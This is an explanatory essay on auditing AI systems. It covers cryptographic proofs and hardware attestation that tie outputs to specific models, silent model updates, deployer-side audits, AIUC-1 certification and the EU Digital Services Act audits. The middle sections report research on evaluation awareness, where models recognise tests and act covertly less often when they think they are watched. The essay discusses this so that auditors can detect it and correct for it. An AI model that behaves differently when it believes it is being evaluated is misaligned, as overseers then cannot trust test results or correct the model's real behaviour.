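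Unannounced requests should therefore look like ordinary ones and come from ordinary accounts. They should also cover all the relevant kinds of customer, because a random sample from one account will miss a different system served only to free users or only in one country. An auditor with access to the company's logs can do better by picking at random from requests that customers have already made, since the company could not have known which ones would be chosen. The auditor would then have to confirm that the logged answers came from the examined model, and the company's word is weak evidence of that.

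### Tying an answer to a particular model

Cryptography offers stronger evidence, starting with a commitment. This is a short string of characters that the company computes by running the model's weights through a public mathematical function. Changing even one weight changes the string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the weights. If the auditor prints the string in the report, the company can't later pass off another model as the one the auditor examined. Even an audit at a low assurance level could then identify exactly which weights the auditor tested.

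A commitment fixes which model the auditor examined but does not show that this model produced a particular answer. A zero-knowledge proof can show this without revealing the weights. In outline, the company rewrites the model's calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications, then produces a proof that a set of weights matching the published commitment turns the given input into the given output. The auditor checks the proof by testing a few mathematical relations, without repeating the calculation. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of the model separately, with commitments linking each layer's output to the next layer's input, so that many computers can share the work.

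These proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 44 minutes for each token (a word or part of a word) from a 7-billion-parameter model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a faster system, zkLLM, on a model of that size. zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. If every request needed one such proof, a single machine would take more than 12 years to cover a million requests, but six and a half hours to cover a sample of 60.

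Proving times are still falling. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves a training step rather than an answer, so its times are not directly comparable. For a 512-token passage, they ranged from 16 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, though some figures are interpolated. The larger model was 104 times the size but took only 8.3 times as long. Frontier models are much larger still, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds that a machine's memory limits which models it can produce proofs for.

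Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also describes a protocol in which the company commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation and then reveals only a few paths through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check takes about 12. But the auditor sees only part of the calculation, and the company has to reveal the weights along those paths. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe another compromise, in which a service records every request in a tamper-evident chain and produces full proofs only for a random sample. They conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs make most sense for audits on demand. A hiring tool is often far smaller than a language model, so its vendor could probably use full proofs sooner.

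Hardware attestation is the most practical method for large models today. The company runs the model in a chip's secure enclave. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software and weights it has loaded, then signs the fingerprint with a key the manufacturer built in. An auditor or customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one in the audit report.

Cai and colleagues measured how much this slows down a model with 8 billion parameters. When the server handled 64 requests at once, as a busy service would, the model produced 943 tokens a second in the enclave and 971 outside it, a loss of less than 3%. With only one request at a time, the loss was about 15%. The main obstacle is that the company has to agree and run suitable chips. The auditor must also trust the chip's manufacturer, which is usually better than trusting the company being audited, though some manufacturers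 also invest in AI companies.

### What a proof leaves out

A cryptographic proof or an attestation covers only what someone has specified. If a fingerprint covers the model's weights but not the safety filter or the hidden instructions that the company adds to each request, the company can change those and every check will still pass. Attesting one server does not show what the others are running. A proof that a model scored 1,000 applicants correctly can't show that the company handed over every applicant's records.

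These methods do not establish whether the test itself was sound. A vendor could test its hiring tool on 1,000 invented applicants who look nothing like real ones and prove that the tool treated them equally, but that result would not show how the tool treats real applicants.

Scaramuzza and colleagues use the Volkswagen case to introduce their zero-knowledge system, but proof that a customer's car ran the approved software would not have caught the company. The cars in the laboratory and the cars on the road ran the same software, and that software contained the cheat. Such a proof helps when a company swaps one system for another, but not when a single system behaves differently under test.

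### How well models recognise tests

Language models can behave differently in tests and in real use without anyone having programmed them to. Researchers can measure evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, by asking the model. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, including ordinary chats and long coding sessions. They showed these to 12 models and asked up to five yes-or-no questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to have emerged naturally.

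Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of the three big developers did better than its predecessors. Those developers have since released stronger models, which probably do better still.

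The scores depend on how researchers run the test. Differences in which model wrote the real-use transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings, although they should have had no effect. Questions that drew out one model's ability could leave another close to guessing. Both problems could have changed the ranking of models, and Li and colleagues corrected for them. Their results still show only what models can do when asked, and a model in the middle of a task may never consider whether it is being tested.

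Evidence about what models notice unprompted comes largely from the developers. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gathers some of their figures. In one of Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Opus 4.7 said in about 9% of transcripts that it might be in a test. Using a method that translates a model's internal activity into words, Anthropic also found signs that a model thought it was being tested in about 26% of the problems in a well-known coding test and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Models therefore seem to recognise tests more often than they mention it, so anyone relying on their written reasoning will miss many cases.

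### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Test results can be misleading if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In an experiment that Vishwarupe and colleagues describe, OpenAI and Apollo Research altered the reasoning of models that sometimes acted covertly against their instructions. Removing thoughts about being tested made covert actions more common, and adding such thoughts made them rarer. Training against covert behaviour also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from the models recognising the test.

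Other results point to a smaller effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing such thoughts made little or no difference to the answers of openly available reasoning models, and another in which the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave worse in a test because it has detected that the situation isn't real. So an auditor can't assume that every test makes a model look safer than it is.

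Where recognition does suppress bad behaviour, the error can be large. Suppose a model does something forbidden in 10% of tasks when it takes them for real and in 1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 26% of the auditor's tests, the auditor will measure

0.26 × 1% + 0.74 × 10% ≈ 7.7%,

which is not far off. If it recognises 90% of them, the auditor will measure 1.9%, less than a fifth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 1.9% more precise but no more accurate.

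Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that auditors should limit their conclusions because a model may recognise that it is being tested. If a model helps with a weapon during a test, it can do so, whether or not it recognised the test. But a finding that it misbehaves in fewer than 2% of cases may not hold outside the test. An auditor can still report that rate, along with the test conditions and how often the model seemed to recognise them.

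### What evaluators do about it

Evaluators can respond by making tests more realistic. Li and colleagues' method also measures how easily models can spot a particular test, so an evaluator can find the most artificial tests and improve or discard them. Some evaluators take real conversations, remove the last reply and have the new model write its own. This keeps the untidiness of real requests, but the earlier replies still contain traces of the model that wrote them.

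Evaluators also look for signs that a model has recognised a test. They can read its written reasoning, but non-reasoning models mention that they may be being tested less than 1% of the time. With access to a model's internals, evaluators can search for patterns associated with recognition, suppress them and see whether its behaviour changes. If it behaves much worse, the original result was too favourable. Researchers can check whether these methods work by using a model that leaves a known marker in its output when it recognises a test, even if it doesn't say so.

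Vishwarupe and colleagues propose comparing the same task in two settings, one that looks like a test and one as close as possible to ordinary use, and reporting the difference. Averaging the two results would hide this difference, because a model that always behaves well in tests and never in real use would have the same average as one that behaves well half the time in each. The comparison depends on how realistic the second setting is, and for some tasks, such as a staged attempt to steal a model's weights, it may be impossible to build one that a capable model would not identify as a test.

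A random sample of what the model has done in real use, including use by the developer's own staff, is the closest equivalent to testing a car on the road with portable instruments. The model had no test to recognise, so the sample shows the behaviour the auditor wants to know about. But sampling raises privacy problems and comes too late to inform the decision to release or first use the model. It is also much better at measuring common faults than rare ones. If hardly anyone asks a model for help with a biological weapon, a sample of real conversations will probably not reveal whether it would help, so the auditor will still need a test that the model may recognise.

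## Changes after the audit and the conduct of deployers

An audit report can soon become misleading even if the auditor examined the exact system people were using. Suppose an auditor finds in January that a bank's chatbot never reveals one customer's details to another. In February the developer replaces the underlying model. In March the bank rewrites the chatbot's instructions and connects it to the payments system, and in April it opens the service to business customers, who ask different questions. The January report was accurate, but it covered a different model, with less power to do harm and different users.

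Outsiders often can't tell when a model has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. None let outsiders confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in the published safety tests. DeepSeek kept the model name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months. It recorded them in its release notes, but customers using that name got each new model automatically.

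A model's behaviour can change substantially while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Even a dated name, which is supposed to fix the version, may not prevent such changes. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes the same test run on a dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. The effect under study was strong in May and absent from all eight runs in June. The researchers attribute the change to an unannounced update, but this is a single case, and a drop to exactly zero could also come from a fault in the test.

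### The same audit a year later

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated one fairness audit over 13 months. Facchini gave each model a start-up's pitch and asked whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied across 216 profiles, and Facchini tested each model on every profile 25 times.

Facchini first ran the audit on four models in September 2025. A year later, Google and Mistral had retired their models, and a hosting company had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service Facchini had used. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same dated name. It favoured founders from elite universities both times, but the advantage had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. The newer models that replaced the other three also favoured these founders, to different degrees.

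A year later, the 2025 audit was therefore still right about the direction of the bias but wrong about its size. The size matters when a rule sets a numerical threshold, such as a minimum ratio between two groups' selection rates. Facchini can't say why GPT-4.1 changed, and has no record from the service of which model answered in 2025. The study also doesn't show that the preference was unfair, since investors may have good reasons to favour some degrees.

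Developers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and they gave less than promised in both cases that Facchini could check. Google released one model on 13 August 2026 and eight weeks later was sending requests for it to a successor. A deployer that commissions a yearly audit of such a model may find that the model has been replaced before the next audit.

### Validity conditions

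An auditor can warn readers about this by stating the validity conditions, which are the facts on which the conclusion depends. An auditor of a hiring tool might conclude that it selects women at no less than 0.9 times the rate of men, provided that:

- the tool runs version 4.2 of the vendor's model;
- the employer's pass mark is 70;
- the applicants are seeking office jobs;
- recruiters read every application above the pass mark.

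If the employer raises the pass mark to 80, the 0.9 figure may still be correct, but the audit no longer supports it. Brundage and colleagues want every certificate to list its conditions and the changes that would require a new review. If a condition no longer held, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone reviewed the change. Aviation already has a similar rule, which requires an approved organisation that no longer meets the requirements to apply to amend its approval.

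*Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), lists many events that should prompt a reassessment. They include serious incidents and changes to the model, its instructions, its data, the tools it can use, its permissions, the human checks on it and the people it serves. AIUC generally prefers to retest only the parts that a change affects, provided the assessed company can show that the rest is untouched.

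It is hard to decide how large a change must be to trigger new obligations. Abraham and Bucknall point out that current rules use phrases such as "substantial modification" but rarely attach a measurable threshold. They propose three triggers. A marked change in what a model can do or refuses to do would require a full re-evaluation. A smaller drift in behaviour would require the developer to update its documents. A change to a component, such as a safety filter or the hidden instructions, would require a public notice within a fixed time.

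Developers could still train a model to look stable on a known set of test requests while its behavior changes on others. If the threshold were so low that every small edit suspended a certificate, they would also have a reason to delay security fixes.

### A yearly audit of a system that changes monthly

Suppose a vendor releases a new version of its hiring tool on the first of every month, and an auditor examines only the version released on 1 January. The audit covers a version that is in use for 31 days, and leaves out the 11 versions in use for the other 334 days of the year. If the auditor takes two months to report, readers get the results on 1 March, a month after the vendor replaced the audited version.

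Suppose an update introduces a fault that stays in the tool until an auditor tests for it. If the fault appears on 1 February, it lasts 11 months. The table shows how long the fault would last under different audit schedules, assuming that it is equally likely to appear in any month and that the auditor always recognises it.

| When the auditor tests | Versions tested in a year | Average wait | Longest wait |
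|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, on 1 January | 1 of 12 | 5.5 months | 11 months |
| Every three months | 4 of 12 | 1 month | 2 months |
| In the week after each release | 12 of 12 | 1 week | 1 week |
| Before each release | 12 of 12 | None | None |

Moving from yearly to quarterly tests removes more than four-fifths of the average wait. The yearly auditor would also miss a fault that appeared in March and went away in August, even though it might have kept hundreds of people from getting an interview.

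Yearly audits still suit things that change slowly, and Brundage and colleagues recommend reviewing a company's governance and safety culture every year or half-year. They also recommend narrower reviews triggered by events such as a new release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of fast-changing behaviour and settings. A triggered review depends on someone noticing the event, and the company usually knows first. Continuous monitoring is quick, but it detects only the kinds of change that someone thought to measure.

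A simple monitor sends the same saved requests to two versions of a system and counts how many outcomes differ. *RADE* (2026) proposes this measure for safety-relevant decisions. If 1,000 saved job applications go through the June and July versions and 30 get a different decision, the drift is 3%. The comparison shows which 30 applications someone should look at, but not whether the July decisions are better.

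Some of the drift may be chance. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, repeating a query to the same version produced a different answer 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. The monitor should therefore run one version twice to measure normal variation. It should also compare each new version with both the audited one and last month's, because eleven updates that each change only 1% of decisions could together change up to 11% of the decisions that the auditor examined.

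### The hospital is part of the system

An audit of a developer provides little information about the choices a deployer makes. A hospital decides which patients a diagnostic tool scores and how high a score must be to alert a nurse. A bank decides whether a loan officer sees the reasons behind a score. An employer decides what happens to applicants just below the pass mark. AIUC argues that an assessment of the model alone cannot establish whether a particular use is properly controlled. AIUC has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells assessments of particular uses, but experience in medicine supports it.

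Epic, an American health-records company, sells hospitals a tool that scores patients for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a 2021 study in JAMA Internal Medicine, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the tool's scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 stays at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Epic had reported that the tool would give a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 76% to 83% of the time. In Michigan it did so 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

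Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the tool flagged 6,971 patients but missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases. About seven in eight of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis, and staff who get that many false alarms may well start to ignore them. Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the tool before using it. If so, a hospital could never have learned from Epic's own tests how well the tool would work there. The study used past records from one hospital, so it can't show how the alerts affected patients' treatment.

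### What an audit of use examines

The Michigan researchers measured local performance, which is the natural starting point for an audit of use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) draws on a list by NIST to add other subjects, including the surrounding equipment and data, how people respond to the system's advice, and the system's security, legal compliance and wider effects on the public.

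Local performance can be hard to measure because the correct outcome may become known late or never. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid their loans, but not whether the people it rejected would have done so. An auditor could ask the bank to approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and see how many repay. The bank would lose money on some of these loans, but without the sample nobody can tell how many applicants who would have repaid are turned away by the tool.

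Logs record what the system recommended and what staff did next. For an AI tool that reads hospital scans, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests looking for clusters of disagreement between the tool and clinicians, repeated incident reports, and sudden changes in the number of alerts, especially after an update. It also warns that logs can be incomplete or lack clinical detail, and that totals can hide serious errors. For example, a tool might miss as many fractures as it did last year, but with nearly all of the missed fractures now in children.

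Companies often promise that a human reviews every decision, so the auditor needs to find out whether reviewers actually examine the decisions. Suppose loan officers override the tool in 1% of cases. That might mean the tool is nearly always right, or that the officers click "approve" without reading. Suppose a careful recheck of a random sample then shows that the tool is wrong in 5% of cases. Even if every override corrected an error, the officers are missing four-fifths of the tool's errors.

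The auditor can also test the officers directly by adding 50 applications with deliberately wrong scores to their work. If the officers catch ten, their review catches about 20% of such errors. The bank would have to stop these decisions from reaching real customers, and the officers should know that such tests happen, though not when. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real workplaces. Most experiments have used artificial tasks, so an auditor has little idea what catch rate to expect.

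The complaints and outcomes of the people affected can reveal problems that don't appear in the logs, such as patients waiting too long because the tool gave them a low score. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that all is well, as experience with New York's hiring-tool law showed, so the auditor should contact a random sample of those affected.

Kim and colleagues have tried a method that covers much of this. It includes a table of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for everyone from managers to the people affected, and a scale for grading the organisation's practices. They found problems specific to each system when they tried the method on the document-tagging and housing tools, and they interviewed six experts about it. They did not test whether either organisation's decisions improved afterwards.

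### When each company holds half the evidence

Suppose a developer releases a new version of a hospital's scan-reading tool on 3 May, and the tool begins to miss small fractures. The hospital's radiologists start correcting it more often on 4 May, but the hospital does not know about the update, and the developer has no patient records. An auditor who visited only one of them would find either a routine release or an unexplained rise in corrections. To explain the missed fractures, the auditor needs to compare the dates from both.

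A contract can make each side pass on its half. The developer could promise to:

- announce every update before it takes effect, and say what changed;
- attach the exact version to every answer, as Facchini recommends;
- keep the old version running until the deployer has tested the new one;
- let the deployer's auditor test the system and see the relevant safety results.

In return, the deployer could report its local error rates, staff overrides, complaints and incidents, with patients' or customers' names removed. The right to test needs to be explicit. Abraham and Bucknall found that the standard terms of six of the nine developers either restrict benchmarking or ban competing uses in language that could cover benchmarking.

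A dentist lacks a large bank's power to negotiate for these clauses, so the law has to set a minimum. The EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to supply instructions that explain the system's accuracy and limits and how people should oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to trained staff with the authority to act, and tell the developer about serious incidents. A deployer that substantially modifies the system takes on the developer's duties.

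The Act also makes deployers keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is less than the gap between yearly audits. An auditor who arrives in December may find nothing from before June. Lawmakers who want yearly audits of use should require at least a year of logs, including which version of the system produced each output. However, keeping sensitive records longer also increases the damage if someone steals them.

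When an audit finds harm, the split in control between developer and deployer can let each blame the other. A fair starting point is to hold each responsible for what it controls. The hospital would answer for the alert threshold and its nurses' training, and the developer for an unannounced update. Each would also answer for failing to pass on a warning the other needed.

### AIUC-1 and quarterly retesting

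AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, is an attempt to certify AI systems that keep changing. It applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, such as answering a customer and then issuing a refund. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the standard has more than 50 controls covering areas such as security, reliability and privacy. An outside auditor checks the controls once a year, and AIUC tests the agent's behaviour every quarter.

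For a refund agent, the auditor would check whether the company has limited the agent's tools and refund amounts. AIUC would then try to trick the agent into making a refund it should refuse. Retesting four times a year improves on a yearly certificate, but if the agent changed every month, eight of its 12 versions would still go untested. The vendor chooses which agent to certify, and Zeltser advises customers to check which agent, model versions and tools the audit covered. Zeltser also advises them to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

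AIUC has a large commercial interest in the success of AIUC-1. It wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop the standard, says that AIUC's team also helps clients fix gaps before testing. The outside auditor is a separate firm, but the client chooses it. Goldman (2025) reports in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that AIUC raised $15 million from investors including a co-founder of Anthropic. Two of Brundage's co-authors work at AIUC, so their paper's support for certificates that lapse after a change is not wholly independent of the company either.

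AIUC's founders reply that they lose money when a certified agent causes harm. This gives AIUC, like other insurers, a stronger reason to be strict about frequent losses, such as mistaken refunds, than about harm to people who can't easily claim. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC discloses its interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers can itself create false confidence.

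Certified companies include the customer-service firm Fin and the coding company Cursor. The accounting firm KPMG has also had an agent certified and is joining the consortium that helps shape the standard. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the American accountants' institute joined AIUC in October 2026 in offering a combined review of AI systems and agents. The review pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established examination of how a company protects customers' data. Desai calls this a promising step, but Desai's firm, Schellman, was the first auditor that AIUC accredited.

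SOC 2 also shows how such a badge can lose its value. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* reports that accountants worry SOC reports will lose credibility as software vendors promise faster and cheaper ones. AIUC could strengthen its case by publishing how often agents fail the quarterly tests and how many insurance claims arise from certified agents.

### What small deployers can afford

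Much of an audit's cost does not depend on the deployer's size. A hypothetical $30,000 audit costs $3 per hire for an employer that hires 10,000 people a year, and $3,000 per hire for one that hires ten. Staff time adds to this. Desai warns that assurance too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market. A small firm might also give up a useful tool, or use it quietly without an audit.

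Money would not solve the whole problem, because a small deployer has too few cases. Suppose a clinic sees ten patients a year with a certain disease and its tool detects the disease in seven of them. The tool's true detection rate among the clinic's patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The clinic could hire an excellent auditor and still not learn whether the tool works well for them.

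Deployers that use the same tool can share most of the work of an audit. If 100 clinics together paid one auditor $100,000 to examine the tool, and $2,000 each to check their own settings and staff, each would pay $3,000 instead of $30,000. Their combined records would also give about 1,000 cases a year, enough to measure performance properly. The auditor should still look for clinics that differ from the rest, since the average can be good even when one clinic does badly. The vendor is best placed to organise the shared audit, but the clinics or a regulator should choose the auditor.

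Lawmakers would do better to base the depth of an audit on what the tool decides than to exempt small deployers. An exemption would give the patients and job applicants of small deployers less protection than those of large ones. Auditors should examine a small clinic's diagnostic tool more closely than the software a large firm uses to sort its invoices.

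## What happens after a finding, and who checks the auditors

An audit finding reduces risk only if someone acts on it. An auditor can do the difficult work of discovering that the developer in the earlier example tested Model B two weeks late, and a year later the company may still be testing its models late.

### From the draft to the repair

Auditors usually show the company a draft before they finish the report. This is fair, because they may have misread a log, but it also gives the company its best chance to get a true finding removed. Executives might argue, for example, that a two-week delay is too short to matter. In Illinois that argument could keep the finding out of the report, because the Act requires the auditor to describe only "material" deviations and doesn't define the word. The auditor can guard against this by keeping the draft, the company's comments and a reason for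 every change, so that an inspector can later see why a finding was removed.

Lawyers will read the draft too. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns developers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which lets a company keep some communications with its lawyers secret. The advice is sensible for a client, but a company that follows it may discuss the worst findings only in privileged communications, which neither the regulator nor the next auditor can read.

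The final report has to reach someone who can order a repair. If it goes only to the manager who approved the late test, that manager may not pass it on. Under the White House accord, a board committee is to receive the auditor's work, but the audit clause in the Illinois Act does not mention the board.

The developer could send staff a memo reminding them to test models before using them, or it could change its servers so that nobody can open an untested model. The server change is a much better repair, but the developer could tell the auditor that it had "addressed" the finding after doing either. To learn whether the repair worked, the auditor has to come back, perhaps after three months, and compare the test date with the date of first use for every model introduced since the repair. Outside reviewers of OpenAI's internal monitoring reported in October 2026 that they had not verified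 the company's repairs.

If the company refuses to fix anything, the regulator can punish it only if the regulator hears about the finding, can prove it, and has a rule that the company broke.

### What Illinois officials can read

The developer's redactions can also keep a finding from the regulator. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the Illinois law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted audit report. The Attorney General might therefore receive a sentence such as "Staff used [redacted] for [redacted] before testing it", and could not tell whether staff had used the model for two hours or two months. The developer might honestly regard both details as trade secrets, since they would reveal an unannounced model to competitors.

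Lawmakers could fix this without making the secrets public. The Act already exempts the full report and the auditor's working papers from public-records requests, so lawmakers would only need to add a right for officials to see the full text. If developers worried about leaks from a government office, officials could read the report on the company's premises, as the auditor may have to. At present, the emergency management agency's yearly report to lawmakers, due from January 2029, must cover safety incidents but need not mention audit findings.

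### How the EU audits large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has produced three rounds of audits, shows what can happen to findings. It requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. The auditors examine how each company handles illegal content, protects children, labels advertising and manages "systemic risks", such as threats to elections. They also look at recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees.

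The DSA is mainly about platforms, but it now also covers ChatGPT, which the European Commission added to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The extra duties apply from the end of December (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). The first audit report is due a year after that, at about the time the Illinois audits begin.

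The auditor rates compliance with each obligation as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the report as a whole is rated anything other than "positive", the company has one month from receiving the auditor's recommendations to adopt an audit implementation report, in which it must explain how it will carry them out. If it rejects a recommendation, it must "justify" its reasons and set out any alternative measures it has taken, according to the text of the law in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

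Regulators receive the audit report as soon as it is complete, and the public gets a version within three months. The company may remove confidential or dangerous details from the public version. But the European Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports* says that redactions must be exceptional, that the company must justify each one to the regulators, and that an unjustified redaction may break the law.

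| Step | Illinois, from 2028 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to recommendations | None required | Within one month, with reasons for any refusal |
| Regulator's copy | Redacted, within 30 days | Complete, without undue delay |
| Public copy | Redacted, within 30 days | Redacted, within three months |
| Reasons for redactions | In the public copy, as far as secrecy allows | To the regulators, for each redaction |
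| Check on repairs | The next yearly audit | The next yearly audit |
| Largest fine | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 6% of worldwide turnover |

The duty to reply is the part most worth copying. It is a small burden, and the company must put any refusal in writing under its own name. However, neither law requires the auditor to return before the next yearly audit, so a bad repair could go unnoticed outside the company for a year.

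### What the auditors concluded

Most of the first audits, in 2024, were negative. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts negative reports for 18 of the 19 services audited, including "qualified" opinions, in which the auditor approves everything except certain points. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) puts the number at 16 (84%). It also reports that 19 of 23 services got a negative overall opinion in 2025. Snapchat passed with comments, the pornography site Stripchat passed outright, and the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

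The overall opinion is a crude measure, because a few failures are enough to make it negative. A platform with 50 obligations, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative opinion, would have only about a 5% chance of avoiding one. Opinions on individual obligations are more informative. KPMG found that the share of negative opinions fell from 11% in 2024 to 6% in 2025, while the share of positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%.

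Some of this probably reflects real repairs. Negative opinions on recommender systems disappeared, and the share of negative opinions on advertising archives, which let the public search a platform's adverts, fell from roughly 63% to 19%. Companies also told auditors about specific changes, such as adding contact points in more languages. But the share of negative opinions rose from 15% to 43% on the duty to promptly tell people who report content what the platform decided. KPMG saw little evidence that short-term fixes in content moderation would last.

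The totals have other weaknesses. Four of the 23 services were new in 2025. The percentages exclude obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion, so the figures can improve if a platform's auditor stops giving opinions on the platform's worst problems. KPMG is also one of the main DSA auditors and has an interest in showing that the system works. The civil-liberties group Liberties compared the companies' own risk reports from the same two years and found "no meaningful evolution" in how they described and addressed threats to elections and public debate.

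### How good the audits were

For *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) read most of the 2024 reports and found large gaps. Ernst & Young (EY) gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok, because the Commission was investigating the companies on those points. The auditors argued that the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Holznagel finds nothing in the law that permits auditors to withhold a conclusion for this reason, and thinks an audit matters most where a regulator already suspects a breach.

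Many auditors also avoided deciding what the law means. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation, so EY mostly copied the law into its report and added Meta's own definitions. For example, Meta defined "timely" handling of a complaint as handling it within 72 hours. Meta supplied part of the standard for its own audit, much as a frontier developer does when an auditor checks whether it follows a framework it wrote itself.

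This caution can make an auditor miss what an ordinary user would notice. The DSA requires very large platforms to offer a feed that does not depend on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this setting after users chose it, but EY did not report this as a problem. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also stated in some reports that they gave no assurance about the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms, which is a very large exclusion because the DSA is partly intended to control recommender systems.

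*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four of these reports and found that auditors' candour could count against a company. TikTok's auditors admitted they lacked evidence about every change to its recommender system, and TikTok received a negative conclusion. YouTube's auditors said they had validated how it separates children from adults, without giving a method or an accuracy figure, and YouTube passed. The researchers saw only the public versions, so the missing evidence may be in a confidential annex. If it isn't, auditors have a reason not to disclose what they could not check.

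### X changes its auditor

FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter), was the most critical auditor in the first round of audits. It gave opinions even where the Commission was investigating, and was the only auditor to find that a platform had failed its main duties on systemic risk. According to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, X told FTI that it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but never produced the assessment.

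X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. Its implementation report cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about the law and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then hired another firm, BDO, which followed industry guidance and drew no conclusions on matters under investigation. KPMG's count for 2025 shows no negative opinions on X's individual obligations. The overall opinion on X was still negative, but only because so many investigations were open.

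Changing auditors is legal, and some audit laws require it. X's stated reason for waiting also had some basis, since the Commission could read the law differently from FTI. But the law let X respond to a damaging finding by writing a letter and changing auditors. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the new auditor to report on every unresolved finding of the old one, and the company to explain why it dismissed its auditor.

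FTI also audits Pornhub. In the third round, published in late 2026, it rejected the company's reasons for not checking every visitor's age and rated it non-compliant on protecting children for the second year running. Both findings were public, but Pornhub still refuses to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

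Fines have come slowly. By KPMG's January 2026 count, the Commission had sent platforms 58 formal requests for information and opened 15 investigations. It had concluded three, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. X was fined €120 million over advertising transparency and misleading verification badges, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The Commission has since ordered AliExpress to pay €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods.

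It is hard to say how much the audits contributed to either penalty. The European Commission bases its decisions on its own findings, and AliExpress's first auditor had given no opinion on how the company managed its systemic risks. The Commission's rules for these audits describe them as one source of information among several, which is a reasonable but modest role.

### Holding auditors to account

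A regulator can check auditors before they start through accreditation, in which an official body confirms that a firm is competent and independent, and can later withdraw its approval. The EU does something similar when member states designate notified bodies, but Illinois has no equivalent. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would have the government license and oversee the firms auditing large frontier developers. Virginia has passed a law that requires officials to study the idea.

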